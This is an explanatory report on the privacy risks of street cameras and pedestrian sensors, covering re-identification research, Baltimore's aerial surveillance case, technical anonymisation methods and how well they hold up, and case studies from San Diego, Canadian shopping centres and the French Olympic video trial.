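Critics argued that the figure was high because the dataset was small. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of records from a million people. El Emam's method, applied to a sample of 200,000, predicted that two known points would single out 30% of the full million.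 Two points actually singled out about 70%, and four points singled out 98%.

Using a statistical model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. The lowest value they could derive without the model was 22%, which rises to 87% with five points. Even 22% is well above the 5% that a United Nations data centre treats as an acceptable risk. The result varies from place to place. In *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from Shenzhen, China.

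All of this evidence comes from phone data, and camera data would differ. A phone company's records already carry one label per customer, so nobody has to work out which points belong together. A camera network has to re-identify the person at every camera. If each link is right 96.5% of the time, as on the Market1501 benchmark, a chain of ten links is entirely right about 70% of the time (0.965¹⁰). At 55%, the PRCC figure for changed clothes, it is right about once in 400 attempts. These calculations assume that links are independent and that cameras perform as well on the street as on benchmarks, which makes cameras look more accurate than they would be. Cameras also miss everything that happens between them, while a phone goes wherever its owner goes.

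On the other hand, a camera places someone within a few metres and to the second, so each correct sighting reveals more than an hourly phone record. Farzanehfar and colleagues expect finer data to make even more people unique. Licence-plate cameras fall between phone records and pedestrian cameras, because a plate gives a car the same label at every camera. Gao, Sun and Cai (2019) examined the privacy risk of such records in *Quantifying privacy vulnerability of individual mobility traces*. For pedestrians, the closest substitute for a plate is clothing, such as a coat, which may change the next day.

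Recording pedestrians only as dots and lines does not in itself protect their anonymity, but keeping the trails short can. *Interactive Surveillance Technologies for Dense Crowds* (Bera and Manocha, 2018) describes software that follows pedestrians and flags unusual movement, such as a sudden U-turn in a crowd. Bera and Manocha wrote that there was "no threat to privacy and anonymity" because the software used only trajectories. People are protected because the software learns from a few seconds of movement and then deletes that history. A trail that short, from one camera's view, would rarely identify anyone.

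### One pixel per person over Baltimore

Baltimore police tested how much they could learn from aerial footage that shows people as dots and their movements as lines. In August 2016, news reports revealed that the department had been working for months with an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to film the city from planes. Public anger ended the project. The police commissioner announced a new version, called Aerial Investigation Research, in December 2019, and a city board approved the contract on 1 April 2020. A private foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for it, and the initial funding request was about $3.7 million.

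The planes flew from around the beginning of May until 31 October 2020. Their cameras took one picture a second, each covering about 32 square miles. The plan was to film roughly 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day, weather permitting. To protect privacy, the contract limited filming to daylight and the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, although the technology could have exceeded both limits. People appeared only as blurred dots, even when a picture was enlarged.

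The police could ask for an analysis after a murder, attempted murder, shooting with injury, armed robbery or carjacking. Between 15 and 25 of the company's analysts worked in two shifts. An analyst would start with the dots at the crime scene and follow each one forwards and backwards through the pictures to see where it went and where it had come from. The reports could list the places those people visited, whom they met, and where the people they met had come from and gone. The contract also provided for linking the pictures to the city's security cameras, gunshot detectors and licence-plate readers. If a dot passed a street camera, the analysts could get a close-up of the person.

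The police said they would keep unanalysed pictures for 45 days. Auditors from the Policing Project at New York University found that the company kept everything indefinitely for the first three months, because of technical problems and officers' unfamiliarity with the programme. After that, the company kept a whole day's pictures if the police asked about any crime on that day and there was relevant footage. Given Baltimore's crime rate, this covered most days. By the end there were 6,683,312 pictures from 1,917 hours of flying.

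A new mayor who opposed the programme took office in December 2020. In January 2021 the police and the company deleted most of the pictures. They kept 14.2%, cropped to the areas around the tracks they had made in 200 cases. The city cancelled the contract in February.

### What the judges disagreed about

The community activist group Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle and two local residents had sued in April 2020, arguing that the programme violated the Fourth Amendment of the US constitution, which bars unreasonable searches. A district judge refused to stop the flights because the pictures showed only anonymous dots and the gaps at night would prevent tracking over several days. In June 2021 the full appeals court reversed that decision by eight votes to seven, holding that looking at the data was a search and that the police needed a warrant to do it.

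Chief Judge Gregory's majority opinion relied on *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which police had obtained a suspect's phone location records. The Supreme Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even though each movement is public. Gregory reasoned that Baltimore's pictures were similar to those records because they covered everyone, before anyone was a suspect, and let the police retrace the past movements of anyone they chose.

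The opinion also explains how police could identify a person who appears only as a dot. An analyst follows the dot from the crime scene to the house where it stays overnight, then resumes tracking from there the next morning. The police combine this with information from their own records, street cameras and plate readers. Once they have identified the person, the judges wrote, the blurred image "does little to shield" them. Gaps in the tracking didn't settle the question either, since the phone records in *Carpenter* had placed the suspect only within areas of up to four square miles.

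The audit included examples of tracking that lasted more than one day, though the court said it didn't rely on them. In one investigation, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and followed the people who came and went. Another report traced a vehicle for three days and listed eleven stops.

Judge Wilkinson, who wrote the main dissent, thought the appeal should have ended when the programme did. He also objected that the court had overruled the district judge on a record of fewer than 100 pages, and had relied on a study of phone data when the trial court could have gathered evidence about the planes. He argued that the Supreme Court had allowed much sharper aerial photography, and that the programme could follow people only for short periods. Analysts couldn't tell whether a person leaving a building was the one who had gone in. Reconstructing a couple of hours of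 someone's movements took hours of work, whereas phone records were cheap and complete. He pointed to the 335 people murdered in Baltimore in 2020, and thought the city's voters and officials should decide whether the experiment was worth trying.

The objection about buildings is serious, because analysts lose a dot that enters a tower of 300 flats, though not one that enters a small house. The audit's examples show that the police sometimes tracked movements over several days, but the clearest example involved a car, which is easier to follow. Nobody reported how often analysts could follow a pedestrian home or how often they got the wrong person. The ruling therefore establishes that one-pixel pictures can be used to identify someone, but not how reliably.

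### Continuous film and separate snapshots

The aerial pictures of Baltimore showed far less detail about each person than New York's traffic cameras record. In a 20-metre view from a New York camera, a pedestrian is about 30 pixels tall and their coat colour is visible. But the planes photographed nearly all of Baltimore once a second, and the pictures were kept for weeks or longer.

An analyst can match dots between pictures more easily when the interval is short. A pedestrian walks about 1.4 metres in a second. If pictures are taken a second apart on a pavement with one person every five metres, usually only one dot in the next picture is close enough to be the same person. The New York counting study had 80 seconds between images, in which a pedestrian could walk 112 metres in either direction. At the same spacing, about 45 people would be within that range, most of them outside the camera's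 view.

Coverage matters just as much. When someone leaves the view of a New York camera, they may turn a corner, take the subway or go into a shop before another camera records them, if one ever does. The Baltimore judges similarly noted that fixed cameras on poles generally capture only individual trips. Dobler and colleagues also deleted nearly all their images, so nobody could later search them for a particular person.

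Separate snapshots still carry some risk. A picture of someone outside a clinic can be revealing if the viewer already knows who was there at that time, and a bright yellow coat may be recognisable at the next camera. New York's public feeds refresh every second or two, so someone who saved them could also follow people across each camera's view. To follow them home, that person would have to match them from one camera to the next by coat colour alone. If the city put a camera on every corner of a neighbourhood, the gaps between cameras would shrink, and a month of stored video would show the same routines as the planes did, in sharper pictures and also after dark.

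## Which other technical protections work, and against what?

A pedestrian counter can discard identifying detail in the lens, in the camera's processor, in the stored video or in the published counts. Until it does, somebody holds recognisable pictures of the people who walked past. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of 112 methods of hiding faces, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) call the choice of stage "primarily a choice of trust model". Nobody has a sharp picture if the lens blurs the scene, but if software blurs a recording, pedestrians have to trust everyone with access to the original. The survey covers only faces, and people whose faces are hidden may still be recognisable by their build, gait or clothes.

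Pedestrians can also try to avoid being recognized or detected. Researchers have printed patterns on glasses, hats and stickers that make face recognition fail, although Wei and colleagues report that many patterns lose much of their effect after a real camera adds noise and compression. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) instead computed walking routes that lowered a pedestrian detector's average confidence by up to 0.13. That reduction would probably not be enough to hide most people from a counter that accepts any score above 0.35.

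### Very coarse sensors and blurring lenses

Some buildings use ceiling sensors to tell the heating system how many people are in a room. *Privacy-Preserving Person Detection Using Low-Resolution Infrared Cameras* (Dubail, Guerrero Peña and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of finding people in infrared images of 32 by 24 pixels, where they appear as warm blobs. A New York traffic camera frame has 110 times as many pixels. The simplest method marks every pixel above a set temperature, which can fail near hot appliances or sunny windows. Another trains a neural network only on images of empty rooms, so the operator needs no pictures of people. The network can reproduce a room but not the people in it, so subtracting its output from the real image leaves the people.

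Dubail and colleagues cite earlier work in which software recognised what people were doing in even coarser images, of 16 by 12 pixels. Those images were taken with a sharp colour camera and then shrunk, so they offered less protection than a sensor that records only at low resolution.

The main drawback is limited coverage. Across a 20-metre street, 32 pixels give 1.6 pixels per metre, so a pedestrian's shoulders would fill less than one pixel. Across a 3-metre doorway, the same sensor gives about 11 pixels per metre, which is enough to show one blob per person, while a face would be less than 2 pixels wide. A city could therefore use such sensors at station entrances or on narrow paths, but not to watch a whole junction. It would also need to check how the sensors were set up, because Dubail's team used ordinary colour video of the same rooms to mark where people were, and a supplier might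 do the same in a street.

A lens can also blur the scene before the light reaches the sensor. Designers add a phase mask, a thin plate that spreads the light from each point of the scene over a patch of pixels. They choose the mask's pattern so that face recognition fails but software trained on the blurred images still works. Wei and colleagues consider this strong protection because no identifiable face leaves the camera, but they warn that hardware limits on resolution, speed and power make it hard to deploy.

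Blurring an image doesn't always destroy its detail. Take the earlier example of four strips of a face with brightness 20, 80, 80 and 20. Suppose a mask sends half of each strip's light to its own pixel and half to the next one. The four pixels record 10, 50, 80 and 50, which looks smeared. But someone who knows the mask can work backwards:

- first strip: 2 × 10 = 20
- second strip: 2 × 50 − 20 = 80
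- third strip: 2 × 80 − 80 = 80
- fourth strip: 2 × 50 − 80 = 20

Real masks spread light over many more pixels, so sensor noise makes the calculation less reliable. A buyer should still ask whether the supplier tested the mask against an attacker who knew its pattern.

### Heat, depth, laser and radar sensors

Todt and colleagues found identification risks in sensors that cities often regard as private. *MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, shows how much these risks differ between sensors. The team, which includes Huang Yongzhen of Watrix, recorded 1,015 volunteers walking a star-shaped route in front of a colour camera, a near-infrared camera, a depth camera, a laser scanner and a radar.

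The team trained a separate network for each type of data on 300 of the volunteers and tested it on the other 715. In each search, the network was given a recording of someone carrying a backpack or wearing different clothes and had to find the same person's ordinary walk, filmed from another direction, among about 28,000 walks by other people.

| What the network received | Right person first, with a backpack | Right person first, after a change of clothes |
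|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 99.2% | 38.5% |
| Outlines from colour video | 94.0% | 47.0% |
| Near-infrared video | 97.2% | 54.8% |
| Depth images | 72.6% | 42.9% |
| Laser scans | 83.9% | 55.6% |
| Radar | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Laser scans identified more people who had changed clothes than colour video or outlines did. A scanner measures the body's surface in three dimensions and ignores colour, which helps planners count pedestrians at night but also helps anyone trying to recognise them.

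Radar protected people best, but not completely. When the gallery held only two ordinary walks per person, the network used radar data to pick the right person out of 715 in about a quarter of searches, compared with 0.14% for a random guess. Adding radar to outlines raised the recognition rate for people who had changed clothes from 47.0% to 60.1%, so a radar counter beside a camera could make the camera's recordings more identifying. Recognition would be harder on a street because, as in other gait tests, everyone the network searched for was in the gallery, and all the volunteers walked the same route close to the sensors.

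The near-infrared camera in this test records reflected light, much like a security camera's night mode, so the test provides little evidence about thermal cameras, which record body heat. De Coninck, Wang and colleagues point out in *Privacy-Preserving Visual Analysis* that a team proposing thermal cameras for private pedestrian detection didn't substantiate its claim that they make identification difficult. Since 2006, gait researchers have had a dataset of thermal recordings of 153 people walking at night.

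An operator could try to name the people in laser scans using ordinary video instead of a gallery of laser scans. Lu and Cheng (2026), in *Text-guided Feature Disentanglement for Cross-modal Gait Recognition*, trained a network to match scans with outlines from ordinary video. Starting from a laser scan, it picked the right person out of 800 in 61.7% of searches on the SUSTech1K dataset. On FreeGait, which researchers recorded outdoors at distances of up to 25 metres, it picked the right one of 695 people in 57.9%. It did slightly worse when it started from video and searched laser scans. For walks recorded at night, it succeeded only about 11% of the time in either direction. A city could therefore link people at a laser counter to video from another street, but many of the links would be wrong.

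Distance protects people from a scanner much as it does from a camera. If a scanner spreads 128 beams evenly over 90 degrees from top to bottom, the beams are about 6 centimetres apart at 5 metres, and about 28 of them hit a person 1.7 metres tall. At 20 metres, only about 7 do. But fewer beams make it harder to separate people who walk close together, which was already a weakness of the laser sensors that the US Federal Highway Administration tested.

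### Processing inside the camera

With on-device processing, the detector runs in the camera unit. It marks the people in each frame, the counter updates its totals, and the next frame overwrites the previous one in memory. Only numbers leave the camera, so someone who breaks into the city's server or intercepts the connection finds no video.

The arrangement doesn't protect people from whoever controls the camera. A software update could make the same unit save faces or search for them, and passers-by would see no difference. NYC DOT says its sensors discard video at once, but residents must take its word for this or rely on an auditor. An auditor could read the source code, check that the camera runs a program built from that code, and record what the camera transmits over several weeks. A short inspection might miss a function that saves images only on request. In Baltimore, auditors found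 that the company had kept pictures for longer than the police had promised.

De Coninck and colleagues describe two practical limits. Cameras powerful enough to run a good detector cost more and wear out outdoors. To protect images even when someone has tampered with the camera, the software should also run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that other programs can't read, but these environments have very little memory and detectors are large.

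Their alternative is to scramble each frame in the camera and send the scrambled version to a detector in a data centre. They train two networks against each other. One scrambles the picture, and the other tries to restore the original. Training makes this quantity as small as possible for the scrambler:

detection error − restoration error

The detection error grows when a standard detector no longer finds the pedestrians. The restoration error is the average squared difference between the original and restored pixels. The scrambler therefore learns to keep what the detector needs and remove whatever else would help restore the picture, without anyone having to list the sensitive features in advance.

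To test the result, the team trained new networks to guess up to 40 attributes of each person, such as sex, age group and clothing, from the scrambled images. On one campus camera, the networks' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The detector's average precision, a score that falls when it misses people or marks things that aren't people, was 89% of what it achieved on the original video. It dropped to about 71% on two of the seven cameras filming a crowded square, so the protection reduces accuracy more in crowds, where planners most need counts. The team didn't test re-identification or gait, so 57% is not the chance of recognising someone.

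The scrambler also works only with the detector it was trained with. With YOLOv8 nano, a small, widely used detector, the score on the same camera was 24%. The team's test board could have run YOLOv8 nano itself at about 49 frames a second, without sending any images. Scrambling makes more sense on cheaper hardware with little memory, because the scrambler has about 40,000 adjustable numbers and YOLOv8 nano has 3.15 million.

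### Counting without looking at individuals

Software can also count people without picking out individuals. The 2008 method of Chan and colleagues estimates the size of a crowd from simple properties of whole moving regions, such as their area. If regions of 4,000 and 8,000 pixels contained 10 and 20 people in the training video, a new region of 6,000 pixels probably contains about 15. The model also has to account for people who block one another from the camera's view.

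The team tested the system on a full hour of video. The system produces no boxes that an operator could crop, follow or compare between cameras. But the camera still films everyone, and somebody has to count people in the training video by hand. The method protects people fully only if the camera calculates the properties itself and sends nothing else. It wouldn't suit a feed as slow as New York's because it relies on motion.

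Some cities want to know how many different people visited a place, not just how many times someone passed, so the system has to detect when someone returns. Researchers have proposed a way to do this without storing faces. The camera converts each face into a code that stays the same across slightly different pictures of one person, then deletes the picture. It enters the code in a Bloom filter, a row of zeros in which each code changes a few fixed positions to ones. If all the positions for a new code are already ones, the person has probably been there before.

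On its own, a Bloom filter would let anyone with the software and a photograph of someone check whether that person had visited. The proposed system therefore encrypts the filter so that a computer can count the entries without decrypting them. This protects the stored records well if nobody misuses the key. However, the cameras have to record faces sharply enough to recognise them, which an ordinary counter doesn't need to do.

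### Blurred and pixelated video

Operators sometimes keep video to check their counts, and researchers publish video so that others can train detectors. The usual protection is to blur or pixelate the people in it. Viewers may then be unable to recognise anyone, but software can compare blurred pictures without restoring them.

Suppose pixelation reduces each face to two blocks, each showing the average brightness of its area. Ann's photograph gives (60, 40), Ben's gives (45, 55) and Cara's gives (70, 70). If a pixelated passer-by has the values (46, 54), the closest match is Ben. An attacker only has to pixelate labelled photographs in the same way as the video and train a network on them.

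In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that neural networks could be trained to identify faces that people could no longer recognise after blurring or pixelation. Zhang, Ye and Yang studied whole-body images in *Learnable Privacy-Preserving Anonymization for Pedestrian Images* (2022). They obscured pictures from the Market1501 re-identification collection and searched them with two versions of the same software, one trained only on clear pictures and the other on both clear and obscured ones.

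| Protection | Right person first, trained on clear pictures | Right person first, trained on obscured pictures too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | not applicable |
| Blurring | 20.6% | 67.3% |
| Pixelation | 20.2% | 64.3% |
| Random noise | 0.6% | 68.7% |

Noise seemed to protect people almost perfectly, but it protected them least once the software had trained on noisy pictures. A supplier who tests a blur only against standard recognition software may therefore report protection that an attacker can easily defeat by retraining the software. Retraining worked less well on two harder collections, where the software found the right person in only 8% to 18% of searches, compared with 67% to 69% on clear pictures.

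Zhang and colleagues also asked ten people whether pairs of pictures showed the same person. They were right for 92% of clear pairs, about 80% of blurred pairs and about 75% of pixelated pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The team's method turns each pedestrian into an obscured figure that an authorised user can convert back into the original. Because this requires the trained networks, the method controls access to the originals more than it anonymises people. Software trained on the obscured figures found the right person in 87% to 91% of Market1501 searches.

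De Coninck and colleagues compared several protections on video from one camera. They adjusted the first three methods in the table so that detection stayed at about 90%.

| Protection | Detection score, compared with clear video | Accuracy of guessing attributes (50% is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.9% |
| Blurring the whole frame | 87.5% | 73.2% |
| Pixelating the whole frame | 91.2% | 72.6% |
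| Adding noise to the whole frame | 87.7% | 74.3% |
| Blurring each detected person | 56.3% | 69.7% |
| Covering each detected person with a solid shape | 27.1% | 67.7% |
| Replacing each detected person with a synthetic one | 93.6% | 63.6% |
| Trained scrambling | 89.3% | 57.2% |

Blurring and pixelation mild enough to allow counting hid almost nothing about people's sex, age or clothing. A city could blur much more strongly, but its detector would miss more people unless it had also been trained on blurred images.

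### Synthetic people and outlines

Drawing an artificial person over each real one worked better than blurring and had little effect on detection. DeepPrivacy2, the generator in the table, replaces the whole body. But it can replace only the people it detects, and in this test it missed more than a third of them, leaving their images unaltered in the video. Any method that first has to find people shares this weakness. The detector in the New York study would have left more than half of the pedestrians unprotected. DeepPrivacy2 also took about 0.6 seconds per frame on the test board, which is too slow for live video but fast enough for an archive.

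In *Towards A Framework for Privacy-Preserving Pedestrian Analysis*, Kunchala, Bouroche and Schoen-Phelan replace people with 3D wireframes. Their software cuts out each pedestrian, fills the gap with plausible background and inserts a body model with 23 joints and 10 numbers that describe its shape. This removes the face, hair and clothes. Planners can still see whether someone is standing, walking or running, which they couldn't if each person were shown as a dot.

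Privacy was measured by a network's score for how similar the original and altered pictures were. A wireframe can look nothing like the original but keep the same movements and proportions. The MHRGait software recognised people from the pose of a similar 3D model, so a published wireframe video would give an attacker something very close to the input MHRGait needs.

An outline hides the face, but most gait recognition systems begin by turning video into outlines, so an operator who publishes only outlines has done the attacker's first step. Hou's team found the right person from outlines in 94% of searches when people carried a backpack. In De Coninck's comparison, covering people with solid shapes still left enough information to guess their attributes better than chance, mainly because the contour was visible, according to the team. To count people, an operator can store only a point for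 each person, which removes body shape, although a long series of points still shows a route.

### Altering the walk

If planners need to see how people move, software could alter each person's gait before storing it. Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (*Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, 2022) tested which features of gait the software would need to change to make people harder to identify. They used laboratory recordings of 20 strides from each of 57 people wearing 62 reflective markers. They removed or changed one feature at a time, retrained the recognition software on the altered data, as a determined attacker would, and measured how often it still identified people correctly.

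- The legs alone were enough to recognise people 100% of the time, but without the legs the software was still right 97% of the time.
- The head alone gave just under 60%.
- One average pose per stride, with no movement at all, gave 91%.
- Smoothing out small irregularities in the walk made no difference.
- Rounding the marker positions very coarsely gave 77%.

When Hanisch and colleagues kept only the finest digits of each marker's position, recognition fell to chance, but this probably destroyed most of what makes the data useful. They conclude that gait data will be difficult to anonymise because many features reveal a person's identity at once, and that reducing a body to a few moving dots can't protect that identity.

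The percentages would be lower in a street, because the recordings were extremely precise and the software already had recordings of other strides by every person. But the result still gives buyers reason to doubt a product that claims to anonymise gait by changing only stride length or walking speed.

### Noise in published counts

A small published count can reveal one person's movements even when several people pass. Suppose a counter outside a block of flats records 3 people between 2 and 3 a.m., and the night porter knows that two of them were himself and a cleaner. If he also knows that only one tenant is ever out at that hour, he can infer from the count that the tenant went out.

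Publishers often leave out small counts, but readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. If a city publishes a count of 40 pedestrians for an hour and counts of 12, 15 and 11 for three of its four 15-minute periods, the missing period must have had 2.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a published number can reveal about any one person, whatever the reader already knows. The publisher adds random noise so that every possible result is nearly as likely without that person's data as with it. For any set of results S, the rule is:

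P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person)

The same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. If one person can change a count by at most 1, the publisher can meet the rule by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The probability density of a noise value x is (ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|), so values near zero are the most likely and values further from zero quickly become rarer.

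With ε = 1, the city might publish 3.4 for the night-time count of 3. The probability density of that result is 0.5 × e^(−0.4) = 0.335 if the true count is 3, and 0.5 × e^(−1.4) = 0.123 if the tenant stayed at home and the true count is 2. The first density is 2.7 times the second, the largest ratio that ε = 1 allows. If the porter had thought it equally likely that the tenant was in or out, he could now be at most 73% sure that the tenant was out.

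| ε | Noise scale | Range of 95% of published values for a count of 3 | Most that a 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 6 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | −3 to 9 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 10 | −27 to 33 | 52% |

At ε = 0.1, the published night-time figure is nearly useless. The same noise would typically change a midday count of 3,000 by about 0.3%, which no planner would notice. Differential privacy therefore has little effect on the usefulness of counts from busy streets but greatly reduces it for quiet ones, where individuals stand out.

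If the city publishes counts from many cameras, someone who walks past ten of them in an hour adds 1 to ten counts. To give that person the same protection, the city has to use a noise scale of 10/ε for every count. Even at ε = 1, the range for a count of 3 is then −27 to 33. If the person walks back the same way within the period, the scale has to double.

Repeated publication has the same effect. If a city publishes the night-time count for 30 nights with fresh noise each time, a reader can average the results and cut the typical error by a factor of about 5.5. For a tenant who goes out every night, 30 releases at ε = 1 add up to ε = 30, which provides no protection in practice.

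A publisher could cap the number of times it counts each person, but the system would have to recognise people from camera to camera to enforce the cap. It could instead protect each passage separately, which needs only the smaller noise scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, though, the limit for someone who passes ten cameras would rise from e, about 2.7, to e^10, about 22,000. Publishing fewer, larger totals avoids some of the difficulty. One weekly figure for a district needs only enough noise to cover the number of times a person might pass its cameras that week, and the total is large enough that this noise distorts it little.

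A detector's mistakes can't replace this noise, because whether it misses a particular person depends on things like light, clothing and crowding, which a reader may know. The publisher has to choose the noise at random and keep it secret. The noise protects people only from readers of the published figures, because the operator still has the counts without the noise.

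## What has happened when street sensors were put to new uses?

An operator can give a camera a new purpose without touching it, by letting another department watch the video, adding software or persuading a parliament to change the rules. Public records show how San Diego, a Canadian shopping-centre company and the French state did this. In a fourth case, strangers could watch the American company Flock Safety's people-tracking cameras because the feeds had no login.

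### San Diego's streetlights

In 2016, San Diego installed streetlight cameras it had bought to measure traffic and pedestrians. The cameras also recorded video, which police later used as evidence. In late 2020, amid protests from privacy activists, the city turned the network off, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023). Two years later, it adopted an ordinance meant to guide decisions about surveillance technology and protect privacy.

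Even with the ordinance in place, the San Diego council voted in August 2023 to let police use cameras and licence-plate readers on 500 streetlights. The City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023) announced the final approval that November, after nearly eight months of discussion. The city signed a five-year agreement with Ubicquia, whose cameras are paired with plate readers from Flock.

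The earlier system began as a traffic meter that police also used, but this time the police were openly the customer. The San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025) even rules out collecting some traffic data, such as direction of travel and the detection of stationary vehicles.

Under the new arrangement, the department must name authorised users in writing and train them. According to SDtoday's *City of San Diego approves the installation of 500 Smart Streetlights*, officers may review footage only for felony investigations and other listed purposes. The trade site Kurrant reports that a city ordinance limits storage of licence plate records to 30 days, while the county sheriff keeps them for a year.

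Mayor Todd Gloria defended the city's streetlight cameras and plate readers by saying they had been proven to help identify and arrest suspects in deadly crimes. Police credited Flock with contributing to more than 400 arrests, the recovery of $6 million in stolen property and a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024, according to Kurrant. These figures are for plate readers, so they are little evidence of the value of filming pedestrians. "Contributing to" an arrest could mean anything from finding the suspect to confirming what officers already knew, and without a comparison with similar cities, it is unclear how much of the fall in thefts the readers caused.

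Police and the vendors also told The Nation that the system records who asked for information and how it was shared, and a police captain said the department regularly audits its use. The captain argued that the cameras intrude less than the phones people carry. Phones may collect more data, but people can leave them at home, while a streetlight camera can record the face and clothes of anyone who walks past. Audits can expose officers who break the rules, but they don't help pedestrians who object to the rules themselves.

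Under the ordinance, the council spent nearly six hours in December 2025 on 54 surveillance policies and approved 52 unanimously. The streetlight cameras passed by 6 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 5 to 3, although most of the hundreds of people who spoke opposed the plate readers (KPBS, 2025). The next day, in *Status of the Agreement between the City of San Diego and Ubicquia*, council leaders LaCava and Lee (2025) asked the police to look for other plate-reader suppliers, citing a significant shift at the federal level since the city signed the contract and residents' concerns about the safety of surveillance data, particularly Flock's.

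Changing supplier may be difficult because the plate readers are physically tied to the streetlights contract. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the police had quietly signed another deal for Flock technology. Meanwhile, the department had presented new usage limits to the city's privacy board and was revising its contract and policy documents with the vendors. Ten years after the first installation, San Diego has more rules about streetlight cameras, and police have more formal access to them.

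### Cadillac Fairview's information kiosks

Cadillac Fairview put cameras behind the glass of digital directories at 12 of its Canadian shopping centres. The software, which the company began testing in 2017, was called "Anonymous Video Analytics", according to CTV News. The company said it wanted to know shoppers' age and gender without identifying anyone. This is similar to pedestrian counting, except that it divides the count by age and gender.

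After media reports about the system, the privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated. Cadillac Fairview argued that it had collected no personal information because the software analysed each image briefly and then deleted it. The commissioners rejected this argument in 2020 and found that the company had collected personal information, including sensitive biometric information, without meaningful consent, according to OIPC Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers' Images*.

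The images were deleted, but the software had turned them into numerical representations of faces, which a third party continued to store in a central database, according to CP24's *Cadillac Fairview collected millions of images of shoppers at malls across Canada*. The British Columbia commissioner's office, OIPC BC, could see no reason for keeping these representations, which numbered more than 5 million.

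Such a database can easily go unnoticed because it takes up so little space. If each face were stored as a typical embedding of 512 numbers, at four bytes per number, 5 million faces would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. The pictures would take up far more space, but recognising a returning shopper requires only the embeddings. Estimating age and gender doesn't require keeping the pictures or the embeddings.

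Biometric Update's *Canadian shopping mall operator disables biometrics after data protection regulator report* refers to 5 million people, but the commissioners counted images. A shopper who used a directory on ten visits could account for ten or more images, so the number of people was probably smaller.

Stickers on the entrance doors had referred shoppers to the company's privacy policy, but the commissioners judged this insufficient because people had no reason to expect a camera in a map of the shops. The company disabled the system but refused to promise to get shoppers' express consent if it used the technology again.

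### The French Olympic trial

France began with a law, though the law came after the technology. Cities and transport operators were already using software to analyse camera images, and its legality was uncertain, according to a Sénat review. In May 2023 Parliament allowed a narrow version of this practice as an experiment until 31 March 2025, mainly with the 2024 Olympics in mind. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the official evaluation, sets out the main limits:

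- Operators could use the software only to secure sports, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people, including the transport that served them.
- It could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, movement against the flow, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires.
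- Face recognition, other biometric identification and links to other databases were forbidden.
- The software could only raise an alert, and a person had to decide what to do about it.

Much of the trial's equipment was already in place. The Paris transport operator RATP has more than 14,000 cameras and added none for the trial. The railway company SNCF connected the software to some of its 11,000 station cameras around Paris. Paris police, however, put up some temporary cameras. By the end of 2024, the trial had covered about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras across all operators.

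The crowd-density function is essentially a pedestrian counter with an alarm. An operator marks an area in the camera's view and sets a limit, for example more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. In the systems tested, the alert identified only the camera, the date and time, and the type of event. The software did not outline the part of the picture that triggered it, and SNCF deleted its analysis of the video immediately.

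RATP's results during the Olympics show how much the usefulness of the alerts varied.

| What the software looked for | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts passed to the security control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Excessive crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 |

Only 14 of 2,085 alerts went further than the first check. Fewer than one in eight density alerts were false, but the committee warns that the figures depend heavily on how each operator set the limits. The software also had trouble counting people packed closely together, a weakness that also worried New York's planners. In Cannes, the system raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Staff handled 25,639 of them and sent no one out in response. The town's system prompted only one street check all year, over a sword that turned out to be a blunt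 prize from a fairground stall.

The operators had a stronger case where few people were on duty. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras in stations and trains, and only a few dozen people to watch them. SNCF's software led to three interventions during the Olympics, all for people in forbidden areas, and RATP halved its response time after an alert. The committee called the operational value limited but real. It also pointed out that the software had less to find than on an ordinary night because the Games had an exceptional number of police and security staff.

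### Why the operators wanted more

The ban on recognising people made some tasks harder. The software missed abandoned bags in busy places because it couldn't tell whether the person beside a suitcase was its owner or a stranger who had just sat down. If it could compare clothes, it could link the bag to the person who had left it. The committee listed this among possible changes for Parliament to consider and noted that the ban on biometric identification could stay.

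RATP staff suggested other uses, including detecting fights and following individuals without biometric analysis, and one employee wanted help spotting unlicensed street vendors. SNCF's video operators mentioned automatic searches for people in live and recorded video. The transport companies also raised the possibility of measuring passenger flows to run trains and buses better. That would turn a security system into a pedestrian counter, the reverse of what happened in San Diego.

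SNCF staff complained that they couldn't switch off a camera that kept raising false alarms, or redraw a detection area, unless an interior ministry representative was present. Such complaints are some of the best evidence that the limits had an effect. The committee found no use for purposes the law didn't allow, and no outside group reported one. But the committee had worked for only about nine months, and Paris police had told it too late about some Olympic sites. It also acknowledged that, after an alert, a human operator could follow someone from camera to camera by eye, as on any large video network.

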